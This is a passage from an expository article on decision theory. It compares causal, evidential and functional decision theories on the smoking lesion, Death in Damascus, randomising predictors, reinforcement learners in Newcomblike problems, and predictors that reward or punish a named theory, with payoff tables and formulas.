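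Two participants in the online discussion of *Alien Implant* disagreed about whether this matters. One said that the lesion differs from Newcomb's predictor because people who have the condition and resist the desire to smoke still die of cancer. The other had described a box that might be either predicting what people do or causing it, and thought the winning move was the same either way. That is correct if nobody can break the pattern, but then people whom the box causes to smoke can't follow the advice to refrain. If people can break the pattern, it matters a great deal whether the box predicts their behaviour or causes it.

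### Comparing agents and altering one agent

When the lesion is strongly correlated with smoking, refrainers are much better off than smokers, yet no smoker would have been better off refraining. As in Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on whether we compare different agents or change one agent's act at the moment of choice. The two problems differ only if we instead change an agent's policy some time before the choice, which can change the prediction but not the lesion.

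| Comparison | Gain from one-boxing instead of two-boxing | Gain from refraining instead of smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Different agents, as one finds them | $979,000 | $979,000 |
| One agent, with its act altered at the last moment | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| One agent, with its policy altered beforehand | $979,000 | −$1,000 |

Changing an agent's policy from two-boxing to one-boxing before the forecast will probably lead the predictor to fill the box, but getting a smoker to abstain, however early, does not remove the lesion.

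MacDermott and colleagues describe how to gather the data for each of these comparisons. An EDT agent can learn what it needs by watching similar agents make the choice and recording how they fare. A CDT agent needs results from an experiment in which the experimenter assigns acts to similar agents at random, in a way a predictor could not have foreseen. For a version of CDT that chooses among policies, the experimenter would assign policies instead.

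If we randomly assigned people's acts or policies in the lesion case, smoking would no longer correlate with cancer, because people with the lesion would be as likely to refrain as anyone else. In Newcomb's problem, choices would still correlate with what is in the opaque box if we assigned policies before the prediction, because the predictor would read the new policies.

The policy test covers every agent that could face the problem, including agents whose policies were assigned at random in an experiment. Some agents assigned to refrain from smoking would have the lesion and others would not, so they would behave alike but have different chances of cancer. In Newcomb's problem, random assignment would produce no such difference between agents with the same policy if the predictor responds only to policy.

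Yudkowsky's 2010 precommitment argument uses the same difference. In it, a CDT agent is offered two binding commitments: to one-box, taking effect before the predictor makes her forecast, and to refrain from smoking, taking effect before any cancer has spread. The agent would eagerly accept the first but reject the second, which costs $1,000 and does not improve its chances of survival. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2004 paper by Simon Burgess for these two answers and conclude that the problems must differ in a way that matters for decisions.

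The argument undermines the claim that one-boxing is irrational because refraining from smoking is. CDT's recommendations for the two problems differ when the agent can still commit. But a causal decision theorist can recommend two-boxing once the forecast has been made. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Burgess takes this view and accepts that rational advice can change over time. They reply that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct one if following it means abandoning it as soon as possible.

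FDT must also distinguish lesions from predictors, even after the forecast has been made. The test is whether whatever sets the payoff contains a model of the agent's decision. This leaves open the point at which the payoff begins to depend on the decision. MacAskill raised this difficulty with a series of cases running from a lesion to a full predictor.

### Why the failure need not favour a theory

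When the lesion is a trait of the agent, the case is unfair to people who have it. It may still be fair to followers of every decision theory, because the lesion may be equally common in each group.

Suppose half the followers of each theory have the lesion, and they value smoking as in Yudkowsky and Soares's formal model. Suppose also that EDT agents believe smoking is strong evidence of the lesion.

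| Theory | With the lesion | Without the lesion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT or FDT | Smoke: $11,000 | Refrain: $990,000 | $500,500 |
| EDT | Refrain: $10,000 | Refrain: $990,000 | $500,000 |

All three groups get cancer equally often. The $500 difference comes entirely from what the agents with the lesion chose, so it is a reasonable basis for comparing the theories even though the case fails the policy test.

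If the lesion affected all FDT agents and no EDT agents, FDT agents would instead average $11,000 and EDT agents $990,000, but this would not be evidence that EDT gives better advice. A trait that affects payoffs spoils a comparison of theories only if it is more common among followers of one theory than another. The policy test checks only whether such a trait exists, not how common it is in each group.

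With the same figures, comparing average payoffs by act can mislead. In a population with equal numbers of CDT and EDT agents, smokers average $11,000 and refrainers about $663,000, but among those with the lesion, smokers are $1,000 ahead. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, classes EDT's mistake as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. On this account, EDT goes wrong when an agent counts itself as part of a group in which a worse choice is correlated with a better outcome, and a hidden fact about the agent itself explains the correlation.

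### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells, a philosopher who defended EDT, offered a way for its followers to smoke. The lesion influences the choice by making people want to smoke, and an agent can notice that it has this desire, or "tickle". Once it has noticed, it already has whatever evidence the desire provides about the lesion. Going on to smoke provides no more:

$$P(\text{lesion} \mid \text{desire, smoke}) = P(\text{lesion} \mid \text{desire, refrain}).$$

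Cancer is then equally likely whichever act the agent chooses, and smoking is worth another $1,000, so EDT recommends smoking.

If agents can observe the desire, a policy must specify what they do with it and what they do without it. Suppose the desire is a perfect sign of the lesion and everyone has the same chance of having the lesion. Each policy then has one distribution of payoffs, so the case passes the policy test. With the values from the formal model, the best policy is to smoke if and only if one has the desire. If everyone follows it, all the smokers and none of the non-smokers have the lesion, so smoking and cancer can have the strongest possible correlation even when everyone has chosen well.

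Casper says the defence may not work if the agent can't examine its own motives, or if it regards itself as one of a group of agents who all decide in a similar way. The second exception applies only if those agents still differ in some way. If everyone with the desire used the same procedure and it always gave the same answer, they would all make the same choice, and that choice would give them no further evidence about the lesion.

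EDT can also recommend smoking if it adopts ratification, Richard Jeffrey's requirement that an agent still endorse its choice after learning that it has made it. An agent sure it will refrain will conclude that it probably has no lesion. It will then prefer to smoke, because smoking would not give it one, so refraining fails the requirement. An agent sure it will smoke will conclude that it probably has the lesion but will still prefer to smoke, so smoking passes.

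According to Yudkowsky and Soares, either defence can produce a version of EDT that smokes, but that version also two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. An EDT follower who adopts either defence therefore gives up the million that was supposed to be the theory's main advantage over CDT.

### Whether the EDT agent has accurate beliefs

Eells also complained that the problem is contrived, because it requires agents to choose without knowing their own desires. Yet in the original story the agent seems to know its desire, since it is told that smoking is worth $1,000 to it. If only people with the lesion value smoking, the agent can infer that it has the lesion. In *The Smoking Lesion Doesn't Really Distinguish EDT from CDT*, by a writer who had earlier used the case against EDT, the lesion likewise makes people enjoy smoking, yet nobody can test for it. Both can be true only if people can't tell what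 they enjoy.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Eells and add another objection. If everyone follows EDT and therefore refrains from smoking, smoking is not correlated with the lesion. An EDT agent's belief in the correlation can be accurate only if it lives among people who decide differently, and it must not know that it differs from them. The problem therefore violates the clause in their definition of fairness that requires accurate beliefs. If the lesion is a trait of the agent, the problem also violates the clause about behaviour. They discuss the case only because of its historical importance and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

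Armstrong makes a related complaint, that the EDT agent isn't given crucial information. In his view, we know that a genetic lesion explains the correlation between smoking and cancer, but the agent doesn't. Someone who knew only about the correlation would be sensible to avoid smoking, as people in the real world were. Armstrong's complaint fits some versions of the story, but not Yudkowsky and Soares's, where the agent knows that smoking is harmless and that the lesion accounts for the whole correlation. That agent lacks information about its own desires and about how its way of deciding differs from other people's.

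### Demski's smoking robots

Demski also considers the original problem ill-posed, since people with the lesion can't be more likely to smoke if they are all EDT agents who refrain. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, he tries to build a version that avoids this objection. ("Steelman" means the strongest form of an argument.)

His agents are robots with two parts. One part holds beliefs about the world but has no information about the robot's utility function. The other combines those beliefs with the utility function to choose an act. The robot can't observe its own calculations, which rules out the tickle defence. Half the robots are smoke-lovers, who value smoking at +10, and the rest value it at −1 because of what it costs. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. Every robot values being destroyed at −100.

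| Act | Smoke-lover | Other robot |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −90 | −1 |
| Refrain | −100 | 0 |

A robot that loves smoking and one that doesn't can both refrain, but the first gets −100 and the second gets 0. The problem therefore fails the policy test, because payoffs don't depend only on behaviour. It still allows a comparison of theories, because smoke-lovers are equally common whichever theory the robots follow.

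CDT smoke-lovers smoke, since the hunter will destroy them whether or not they do. For EDT, Demski assumes that every robot occasionally tries an act at random. If EDT smoke-lovers smoked no more often than other robots, smoking would be no evidence of being a smoke-lover, so they would all choose to smoke. But if they all smoked, smoking would be an almost certain sign of destruction, so they would all refrain. They therefore smoke at some rate in between, at which smoking and refraining look equally good to them.

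When almost every robot refrains, a robot that refrains has about a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover, so an EDT smoke-lover values refraining at −50. If $x$ is the chance that a robot that smokes is a smoke-lover, it values smoking at $10 - 100x$. Smoking and refraining have equal value when $x = 0.6$, so smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the other robots. If the others smoke by accident once in a thousand, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times in a thousand. EDT robots therefore average about −50, while CDT robots average −45.

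In this version, the EDT robots' beliefs about the correlation are accurate, so the objection that the problem misleads them no longer applies. Demski says that choosing a policy in advance doesn't help either, because the robots have no earlier state of ignorance from which they could choose better. In XOR blackmail, by contrast, EDT agents who choose a policy beforehand refuse to pay. MacDermott and colleagues are more optimistic about EDT that chooses among policies. They think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only in cases that may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

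Demski admits that a robot without access to its own utility function is badly designed, and one of his readers used the same design against CDT. In the reader's version, the hunter still destroys every smoke-lover, and the robots don't mind being destroyed. A smoke-lover values smoking at 10 if it is then destroyed, but at −90 if it survives, because it becomes ill. Other robots value smoking at −100 and never smoke. Since every smoke-lover is destroyed, a smoke-lover would gain 10 by smoking. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers smoke, so if it smokes, the hunter will destroy it and it will gain 10. A CDT smoke-lover gives itself a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover whether or not it smokes, so it values smoking at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40 and refrains.

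Another reader defended CDT with the example of a magic sword that rewards good people who pick it up and curses evil ones. Someone who can't tell whether they are good or evil, and who thinks most people are evil, has good reason to leave the sword alone. Examining their own values would help them decide, but the robots can't examine theirs.

The reader who proposed the second robot case traced the trouble to an inconsistency in the calculation. The robot is unsure whether it is a smoke-lover, but it uses a smoke-lover's values even when considering the possibility that it isn't one. Yudkowsky and Soares's formal model has the same feature. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent has the lesion and $q$ the probability that it would smoke without it. An FDT agent with the lesion values smoking, in dollars, at

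$$11{,}000p + (1-p)(990{,}000 + 1{,}000q).$$

The last term counts smoking as worth $1,000 to an agent without the lesion, when it would cost that agent $1. The error doesn't change FDT's advice, because the same term appears in the value of refraining and cancels out, leaving smoking ahead by $1{,}000p$ dollars. If Demski's robots instead valued each possibility by the utility function they would have in it, smoke-lovers and other robots would do the same calculation and make the same choice, so smoking would no longer be evidence of being a smoke-lover.

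## Death in Damascus and predictors no choice can beat

Demski's hunter destroys every smoke-lover, whatever it does. In Death in Damascus, the predictor kills everyone, because he always foresees where they will go.

Gibbard and Harper used the story in their 1978 paper. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees overnight to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death says he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

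Yudkowsky and Soares turn this into a decision problem. Death has a book that lists, without error, where each person will be on the day he comes for them. An agent in Damascus learns that Death is coming tomorrow. It can stay or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. The agent survives only if Death goes to the other city, and survival is worth $1,000,000.

| Act | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
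| Stay | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Since Death is always right, everyone who stays gets $0 and everyone who flees loses $1,000. The problem therefore passes the action test. It also passes the policy test, because a policy is again just a choice of act. Both results assume that Death predicts each agent individually, since a Death who based predictions on national habits could kill one agent who stays and miss another.

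A problem is hostile if every available policy has a bad result, and unfair if agents with the same policy have different prospects. Death in Damascus is hostile but fair. A problem can also be unfair without being hostile, for example if a predictor gives $1,000,000 to alphabetical agents and $2,000,000 to everyone else. Hostile problems can still help compare theories. Agents die in Damascus or Aleppo whichever theory they follow, but those who stay in Damascus save $1,000.

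### Why CDT's advice is unstable

CDT compares the two acts while holding Death's location fixed. The agent doesn't know that location, but what it expects to do is evidence about it. If it thinks it will stay with probability $s$, it should also think that Death will be in Damascus with probability $s$. In dollars, CDT then values the acts at

$$\text{stay: } 1{,}000{,}000(1-s), \qquad \text{flee: } 1{,}000{,}000s - 1{,}000.$$

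Suppose the agent is 90% sure it will stay. Staying is then worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000, so CDT recommends fleeing. But an agent that knows it follows CDT will expect to flee, which is evidence that Death will be in Aleppo. Once it is 90% sure it will flee, staying is worth $900,000 and fleeing $99,000, so CDT recommends staying. So neither choice is ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe four ways out of this loop. The agent could go on believing it will stay even as it rides to Aleppo. It could keep revising its beliefs until Death arrives. It could give up after some revisions and do whatever CDT then recommends. Or it could settle into stable uncertainty and let a pseudo-random source decide. The source's output looks random to the agent, but Death can predict it.

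Arntzenius and the philosopher James Joyce both favour the fourth way. As *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains, the agent starts out unsure what it will do and works out the value of each act. Because it considers itself rational, it becomes somewhat more confident that it will perform the better one. This changes its beliefs about Death's location, so it works out the values again. With suitable revisions, it eventually reaches an equilibrium where both acts have the same value:

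$$1{,}000{,}000(1-s) = 1{,}000{,}000s - 1{,}000, \qquad s = 0.5005.$$

The agent then thinks it has a 50.05% chance of staying and a 49.95% chance of fleeing. Joyce holds that the agent may do either. Arntzenius thinks that at this point CDT specifies only what the agent should believe, not what it should do.

At the equilibrium, CDT values each act at $499,500, as if the agent had about an even chance of survival. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $500,500, which counts the $1,000 as a gain from staying instead of a cost of fleeing.) But the agent is certain to die, and if it flees 49.95% of the time, it also loses $499.50 on average.

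FDT recommends staying. An FDT agent assumes that if its decision function gave a different output, Death's book would list a different city. It therefore compares dying in Damascus for free with paying $1,000 to die in Aleppo. EDT also recommends staying, because either choice is conclusive evidence of where Death will be.

Gibbard and Harper accept the instability. In their view, any reason the man has to think he will go to Aleppo is a reason to think he would live longer in Damascus, and the same holds with the cities swapped. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this follows only if we imagine the choice changing while the prediction stays the same.

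### A coin that Death cannot foresee

Ahmed's 2014 paper *Dicing with Death* adds an option that gives the agent a chance of survival. The agent can buy a truly random coin and let the toss decide where to go. Death can foresee whether the agent will buy the coin and follow it, but not how the coin will land. The table uses Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs and prices the coin at $1.

| Policy | Result | Average payoff |
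|---|---|---|
| Stay | Dies | $0 |
| Flee | Dies | −$1,000 |
| Buy the coin and follow it | Survives half the time | $499,499 |

This version fails the action test. Suppose two agents buy the coin. One always stays, while the other stays on heads and flees on tails. The coin lands heads for both, and both stay. Death foresaw that the first agent would stay, and kills it. He had to guess where the second would go, and if he guessed Aleppo, it survives. The agents then get different payoffs, even though they performed the same acts and the coin landed the same way for both.

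This version passes the policy test, because always staying is a different policy from staying with probability 0.5. But the probabilities in a policy must then be real chances, not just the agent's uncertainty about itself. An agent with a pseudo-random source may think it is equally likely to stay or flee, but its program already determines which it will do. That action is its policy, and it dies like every other agent with the same policy. If we said its policy was fifty-fifty, it would share that policy with an agent that follows the coin, but only the agent following the coin would have a chance of survival, so the problem would fail the test.

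CDT never recommends buying the coin. Wherever Death is, an agent that follows the coin has an even chance of avoiding him and an even chance of paying for the journey, so CDT values the coin at $499,499. The values of staying and fleeing always add up to $999,000, so at least one is worth $499,500 or more, which beats the coin by at least $1. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wildly irrational", since the agent knows it will die without the coin and has a 50% chance of living with it.

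The same mistake can cost a CDT agent money. The LessWrong wiki's *Death in Damascus* describes a $1 ticket that pays $11 if the agent survives. A CDT agent that doesn't revise its beliefs while choosing will buy the ticket when it chooses a city. Once it has chosen, it realises the ticket is worthless and will sell it back for a cent, so the seller makes 99 cents. Revising its beliefs first doesn't help if the agent ends up at Joyce's equilibrium, where it acts as if it had about an even chance of survival and so values the ticket at about $5.50.

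### Replies on behalf of CDT

Schwarz answered Ahmed in a 2017 post, also called *Dicing with death*. A CDT agent that can't settle on a city must break the tie somehow, and the result will look random to it. The agent's success depends on whether Death can foresee that result. In Schwarz's version, going to Aleppo is free and using the coin costs a small fee.

| What Death can foresee | Undecided CDT agent | EDT agent |
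|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | Survives half the time | Survives half the time if it buys the coin |
| Only the coin | Survives half the time | Dies if it goes to Aleppo, which EDT permits |
| Only the tie-break | Dies | Buys the coin and survives half the time |
| Both | Dies | Dies |

Ahmed's objection needs the third row. Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision there. An undecided agent knows that Death will foresee how it breaks the tie, so remaining undecided means certain death. CDT therefore ranks going straight to either city, or buying the coin, above remaining undecided. But if the agent were sure it would buy the coin, CDT would rank going straight to Aleppo slightly higher than buying it. So no choice or state of indecision is stable.

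Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. Suppose the agent had to give up its arms to get the coin. An agent confident that it would use the coin would think that if it went straight to Aleppo instead, it would have a fair chance of surviving with its arms intact. He suggests that decision theory may provide no guidance in such a case, or may need an extra rule for choosing among unstable options. One such rule would rank options by how good each looks to an agent that has settled on it, which would put buying the coin first. A causal decision theorist could then pay the $1, but only by adding this rule to the requirement that a choice be stable.

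Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, accepts Ahmed's proof that CDT never recommends the coin but doubts that Death could foresee how the agent breaks the tie. Statistics about the agent's past wouldn't be enough, because the agent has never met Death before. Simulating the agent's deliberation would let Death predict only that it reaches equilibrium, at which point even the agent doesn't know what it will do. If Death can't foresee the tie-break, the agent can randomise for free and doesn't need the coin.

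This shows that simulating the agent's reasoning might not be enough, but simulating its whole brain could include whatever breaks the tie. Death may be able to predict the result even though the agent can't. Yudkowsky and Soares also specify a deterministic world, so the agent's tie-break isn't a matter of chance.

Lu also argues that CDT would be right even if Death could foresee the tie-break, and compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties, and the kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. The first goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles until the last moment, so the gadget stops him from predicting the shot. The second makes his prediction when the kicker steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that the gadget is useless against him, since it can't change his prediction, and that Death is like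 the second goalkeeper.

But if the second goalkeeper saves 99% of shots that kickers choose themselves and only half of those the gadget chooses, kickers who use the gadget score far more often. Lu concedes that causal decision theorists would do badly against a Death like this if they couldn't randomise without a penalty. As in Newcomb's problem, the disagreement is over whether to compare different agents or to hold the prediction fixed and change one agent's act.

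*Cheating Death in Damascus* offers another case, Death on Olympus, to avoid the dispute about equilibria. Survival is now worth $1,000 and travel to Aleppo is free. The agent can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501.

| Act | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
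| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing pays less than either alternative, so every standard version of CDT rules it out. CDT agents meet Death in one of the cities and get nothing, while EDT and FDT agents climb and get $500. This case passes both tests, but it gives a committed two-boxer no new reason to concede, because a climber who meets Death on Olympus would have lived by going anywhere else, just as a one-boxer would have gained $1,000 by taking both boxes.

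### Learning by trial and error

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied what happens when a program has to learn such problems from experience. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In a Newcomblike decision process, these probabilities can also depend directly on the program's policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The next state and the reward are drawn from

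$$T(s,a,\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad R(s,a,s',\pi),$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. For example, other drivers may cut in front of a driverless car more often if they know that its policy is cautious. Every problem of this kind passes the policy test, because $T$ and $R$ use no other information about the program.

Their version of Death in Damascus has a single state. Survival is worth 10 and death 0, and there is no charge for going to either city. Death knows the policy but not which action the program will draw from it, and he goes to each city with the same probability as the program. A program that stays with probability $p$ averages $20p(1-p)$. This is zero if the program always makes the same choice and highest, at 5, when $p = 0.5$, so randomising works as well as Ahmed's coin and costs nothing. An ordinary Markov decision process always has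 a best policy that doesn't randomise, but in this problem the only best policy does.

Bell and colleagues consider value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. Let $q_\pi(a \mid s)$ be the true value of action $a$ in state $s$ for a program with policy $\pi$. The policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it ever takes is the best one given that policy:

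$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; a \in \arg\max_{a'} q_\pi(a' \mid s).$$

They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be strongly ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. Otherwise its estimates would eventually show that another action was better, and its behaviour would change. They also prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy.

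A ratifiable policy need not be a good one. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the clear box holds 5. Two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy, so a learner that meets the conditions can settle only on two-boxing. It then earns 5, although one-boxing would earn 10. A learner that stops exploring can also settle on one-boxing, because it may never find out that two-boxing would earn more.

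In Death in Damascus, mixing evenly between the cities is the only strongly ratifiable policy and also the best one, but some learners can't reach it. An "epsilon-greedy" learner takes the action with the highest estimated payoff, apart from increasingly rare random trials. It never mixes evenly, so it can't settle on any policy. Like a CDT agent caught in the loop, it keeps changing which city it prefers. While it mostly stays in Damascus, Death is mostly there and Aleppo looks better, but once it mostly goes to Aleppo, Damascus looks better.

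A "softmax" learner gives every action some probability, with more for actions it estimates to be better, and a temperature setting controls how strongly it favours the one with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues tested this kind of learner on an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. They made the temperature after $n$ rounds proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ meant faster cooling. They ran 20,000 trials of 5,000 rounds for most values of $\alpha$, and 510,000 for each value they tested between 0.5 and 0.55, where the success rate changed abruptly. The learner reliably found the best policy if it cooled slowly enough.

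Slow cooling doesn't always help a learner settle. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability. A softmax learner close to that policy tends to move away from it, and they proved that the learner almost surely never settles. They suspect the same of a form of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent copies the learner's probabilities and the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. In five runs of this game, epsilon-greedy learners kept switching between actions at longer and longer intervals, but Bell and colleagues have not proved that this continues forever.

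Later work has looked for ways to reach the best policy even when it isn't ratifiable in the usual sense. Cooper and colleagues study a CDT agent that suspects it may be a simulation. They show that the policy this agent would have committed to beforehand can be ratifiable for it, but only if it has the right account of how its choice as a simulation affects the outcome. In one of their examples, applying the dependence function to that choice doesn't work.

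Aryal and colleagues avoid the problem by having their infra-Bayesian agent compare whole policies instead of single actions. They report that it behaves optimally in both versions of Death in Damascus, including where it has to randomise, but they give no figures for these cases. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so these results don't show that it can learn the best policy by trial and error.

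## Predictors that reward or punish a named theory

Death kills everyone, whichever theory they follow, but other predictors single out one theory. Some check which theory the agent follows and set its payoff accordingly, which fails the policy test. Others simulate a follower of one theory and set everyone's payoffs by what the simulation does. These can pass the test, although followers of the simulated theory still do worst.

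### Predictors that check the theory

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper describes a predictor who rewards alphabetical decision theory. She puts $1,000,000 in box A if and only if she expects the agent to choose its box alphabetically. An alphabetical agent takes A and gets the million, but an agent that takes A because it likes the colour finds the box empty.

Yudkowsky points out that a program able to rewrite its own code could still win. It could add a one-time exception to pick alphabetically, without working out the consequences. He assumes that this would satisfy the predictor, but that calculating which box is worth more and then taking A would not. So two programs could behave alike in every problem, including this one, and still get different amounts.

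In another example, the predictor scans an agent's brain and leaves the opaque box empty if she finds CDT. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, posted in 2012 by the forum user drnickbone, describes a similar case called Discrimination, where the predictor leaves the box empty if she detects TDT and fills it for everyone else. In both cases the agent's choice has no bearing on what is in the box, so every theory recommends taking both boxes.

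| Problem | Policy both agents follow | Favoured agent | Other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical boxes | Take box A | Alphabetical: $1,000,000 | Chooses by colour: $0 |
| Brain scan for CDT | Two-box | Alphabetical: $1,001,000 | CDT: $1,000 |
| Discrimination | Two-box | CDT: $1,001,000 | TDT: $1,000 |

All three problems fail the action test and the policy test, whether the predictor reads the agent's theory from its code or infers it from some trait. Discrimination also fails the all-problems test if the predictor looks for TDT's reasoning itself. An agent that used a table listing what TDT would do in every problem would behave exactly like TDT without doing any reasoning, so the predictor would fill the box for that agent.

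The TDT agent in Discrimination hasn't made a mistake, since $1,000 is all it could get. A participant in the discussion of drnickbone's post argued that a theory should still do as well as it can on an unfair problem. Suppose Newcomb's problem also paid every CDT agent a billion dollars, whatever it chose. CDT agents would end up richest, but a TDT agent should still one-box and collect $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.

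### Problem 1: a simulation of someone else

Drnickbone wanted a problem that TDT agents do badly on even though nobody checks which theory they use. In Problem 1, the predictor announces that before the agent entered the room, she simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent one-boxed, and nothing if it two-boxed. The other box always holds $1,000, and she doesn't reveal what the simulated agent did.

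| Visitor's choice | Simulated TDT agent one-boxed | Simulated TDT agent two-boxed |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Newcomb's problem has the same four payoffs, but no agent can get $0 or $1,001,000 because the predictor is perfect. In Problem 1 this restriction applies only to TDT agents, because only their choice has to match the simulation's.

A TDT agent reasons that if it two-boxes, the simulated agent will have two-boxed too, leaving it with only $1,000. It therefore one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. The simulated agent reasons the same way, so the box is full for every visitor. A CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. An EDT agent can work out what the simulated agent did and also take both boxes.

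Problem 1 passes all three tests. The predictor never examines the visitor, and the simulated agent makes the same choice whoever the visitor is, so that choice is a constant in the problem, like the $1,000 in the other box. Everyone who one-boxes gets $1,000,000, and everyone who two-boxes gets $1,001,000. The gap can be much larger than $1,000, because the smaller prize can be anything up to $1,000,000. At that limit, a CDT agent gets twice as much as a TDT agent.

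Each policy earns the same in Problem 1 as it would in a plain offer of two full boxes. A TDT agent would take both boxes if someone simply offered them. It leaves $1,000 behind in Problem 1 only because a simulation of TDT determined one box's contents.

A participant in the discussion described a version that treats CDT and TDT symmetrically. The predictor tosses a coin, simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails, and fills the box if the simulated agent one-boxes. The table gives the average payoff to followers of each theory.

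| | Other theory one-boxes | Other theory two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Own theory one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Own theory two-boxes | $501,000 | $1,000 |

TDT agents one-box and average $500,000, while CDT agents two-box and average $501,000. (The participant gave $500,500 for CDT, an arithmetic error.) TDT can't catch up by recommending two-boxing, because both groups would then get $1,000. But another participant replied that CDT's recommendation is still a mistake. If CDT recommended one-boxing, its followers would average $1,000,000. Its advice costs them $499,000 and TDT agents $500,000, so CDT agents come out ahead only because the advice costs them $1,000 less.

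### Whether all visitors face the same problem

The simulated agent in Problem 1 hears the same announcement as everyone else. If the announcement is true in the simulation, there must have been an earlier simulation, and another before that, without end. The predictor can avoid this by announcing that either she has already run the simulation or the listener is the simulation.

One participant objected that visitors then don't all face the same problem. A CDT agent knows that it isn't the simulated agent, but a TDT agent can't rule out that it is. The TDT agent lacks this information because it runs TDT, not because of anything it chose.

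Suppose the predictor gives every visitor, real or simulated, a card stating whether that visitor runs the simulated theory. One possible policy is to one-box on a "yes" card and two-box on a "no" card. A TDT agent with this policy gets $1,000,000, and a CDT agent with the same policy gets $1,001,000. This version fails the policy test because, as with the doorkeeper's rooms, the agent's algorithm determines what it observes. Without cards, all visitors hear the same words, and each uses what it knows about its own code to work out whether it runs the simulated theory. Problem 1 passes only if that self-knowledge doesn't count as an observation.

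It can also be unclear which agents the simulation puts at a disadvantage. Suppose two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, are identical except for a line of code that gives the program's name and has no effect when it runs. The predictor reveals that she simulated Alice. Alice can't tell herself apart from the simulation, so she one-boxes. Bob can see that he isn't the simulated program, and one participant argued that he can safely two-box and get $1,001,000. If the predictor revealed only that she had simulated some TDT agent, Bob couldn't tell that he wasn't the simulated program, so he would one-box too.

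Drnickbone saw two difficulties with Bob's strategy. The predictor could simulate Bob instead, and then Bob would lose $1,000. And if TDT programs treat each other as distinct because of trivial differences, they may stop cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma with anything but exact copies of themselves.

The participant answered that the prisoner's dilemma is symmetrical. Alice and Bob each face a program identical to themselves except for its name, so each can expect the other to make the same choice. In Problem 1, the simulated Alice faces a simulation of herself, whereas Bob faces a simulation of someone else. Bob can therefore think that Alice reasons as he does in both problems and still expect her to choose differently in Problem 1. Whichever view of Bob is right, Problem 1 passes the policy test, because he gets more than Alice only if he chooses differently.

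### Problem 2: the box TDT is least likely to take

The loss is much greater in drnickbone's Problem 2. The agent may take only one of ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000. The predictor has simulated TDT agents facing this problem and put the money in the box they were least likely to take. If several boxes tied, she chose the lowest-numbered one.

A TDT agent's chances of taking each of the ten boxes add up to 100%, so its chance of taking the least likely box can't exceed 10%. It reaches 10% by choosing among the boxes with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie for least likely, and the money goes in box 1.

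| Policy | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Take box 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Take any other box | $0 |
| Take each box with equal probability | $1,000,000 with probability 0.1, otherwise $0 |

A CDT or EDT agent can work this out, take box 1 and win every time. A TDT agent can't do the same, because if TDT recommended box 1, the other nine boxes would tie for least likely to be chosen and the money would be in box 2. With a hundred boxes, a TDT agent's chance of winning would fall to 1%, while other agents could still win every time.

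Problem 2 passes the policy test because the money is in the same place for every visitor. It also passes the action test, since a TDT agent that happens to pick box 1 gets the million like anyone else.

The result depends on whether the predictor can tell that the ten probabilities are exactly equal. If she only counted how often each box came up in a limited number of simulations, chance would decide which box came up least. Other agents couldn't foresee which one that would be, and everyone would have about a 10% chance of winning. She could avoid this by analysing the program's code, or by treating small differences between the counts as ties.

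### Changing the test or the comparison

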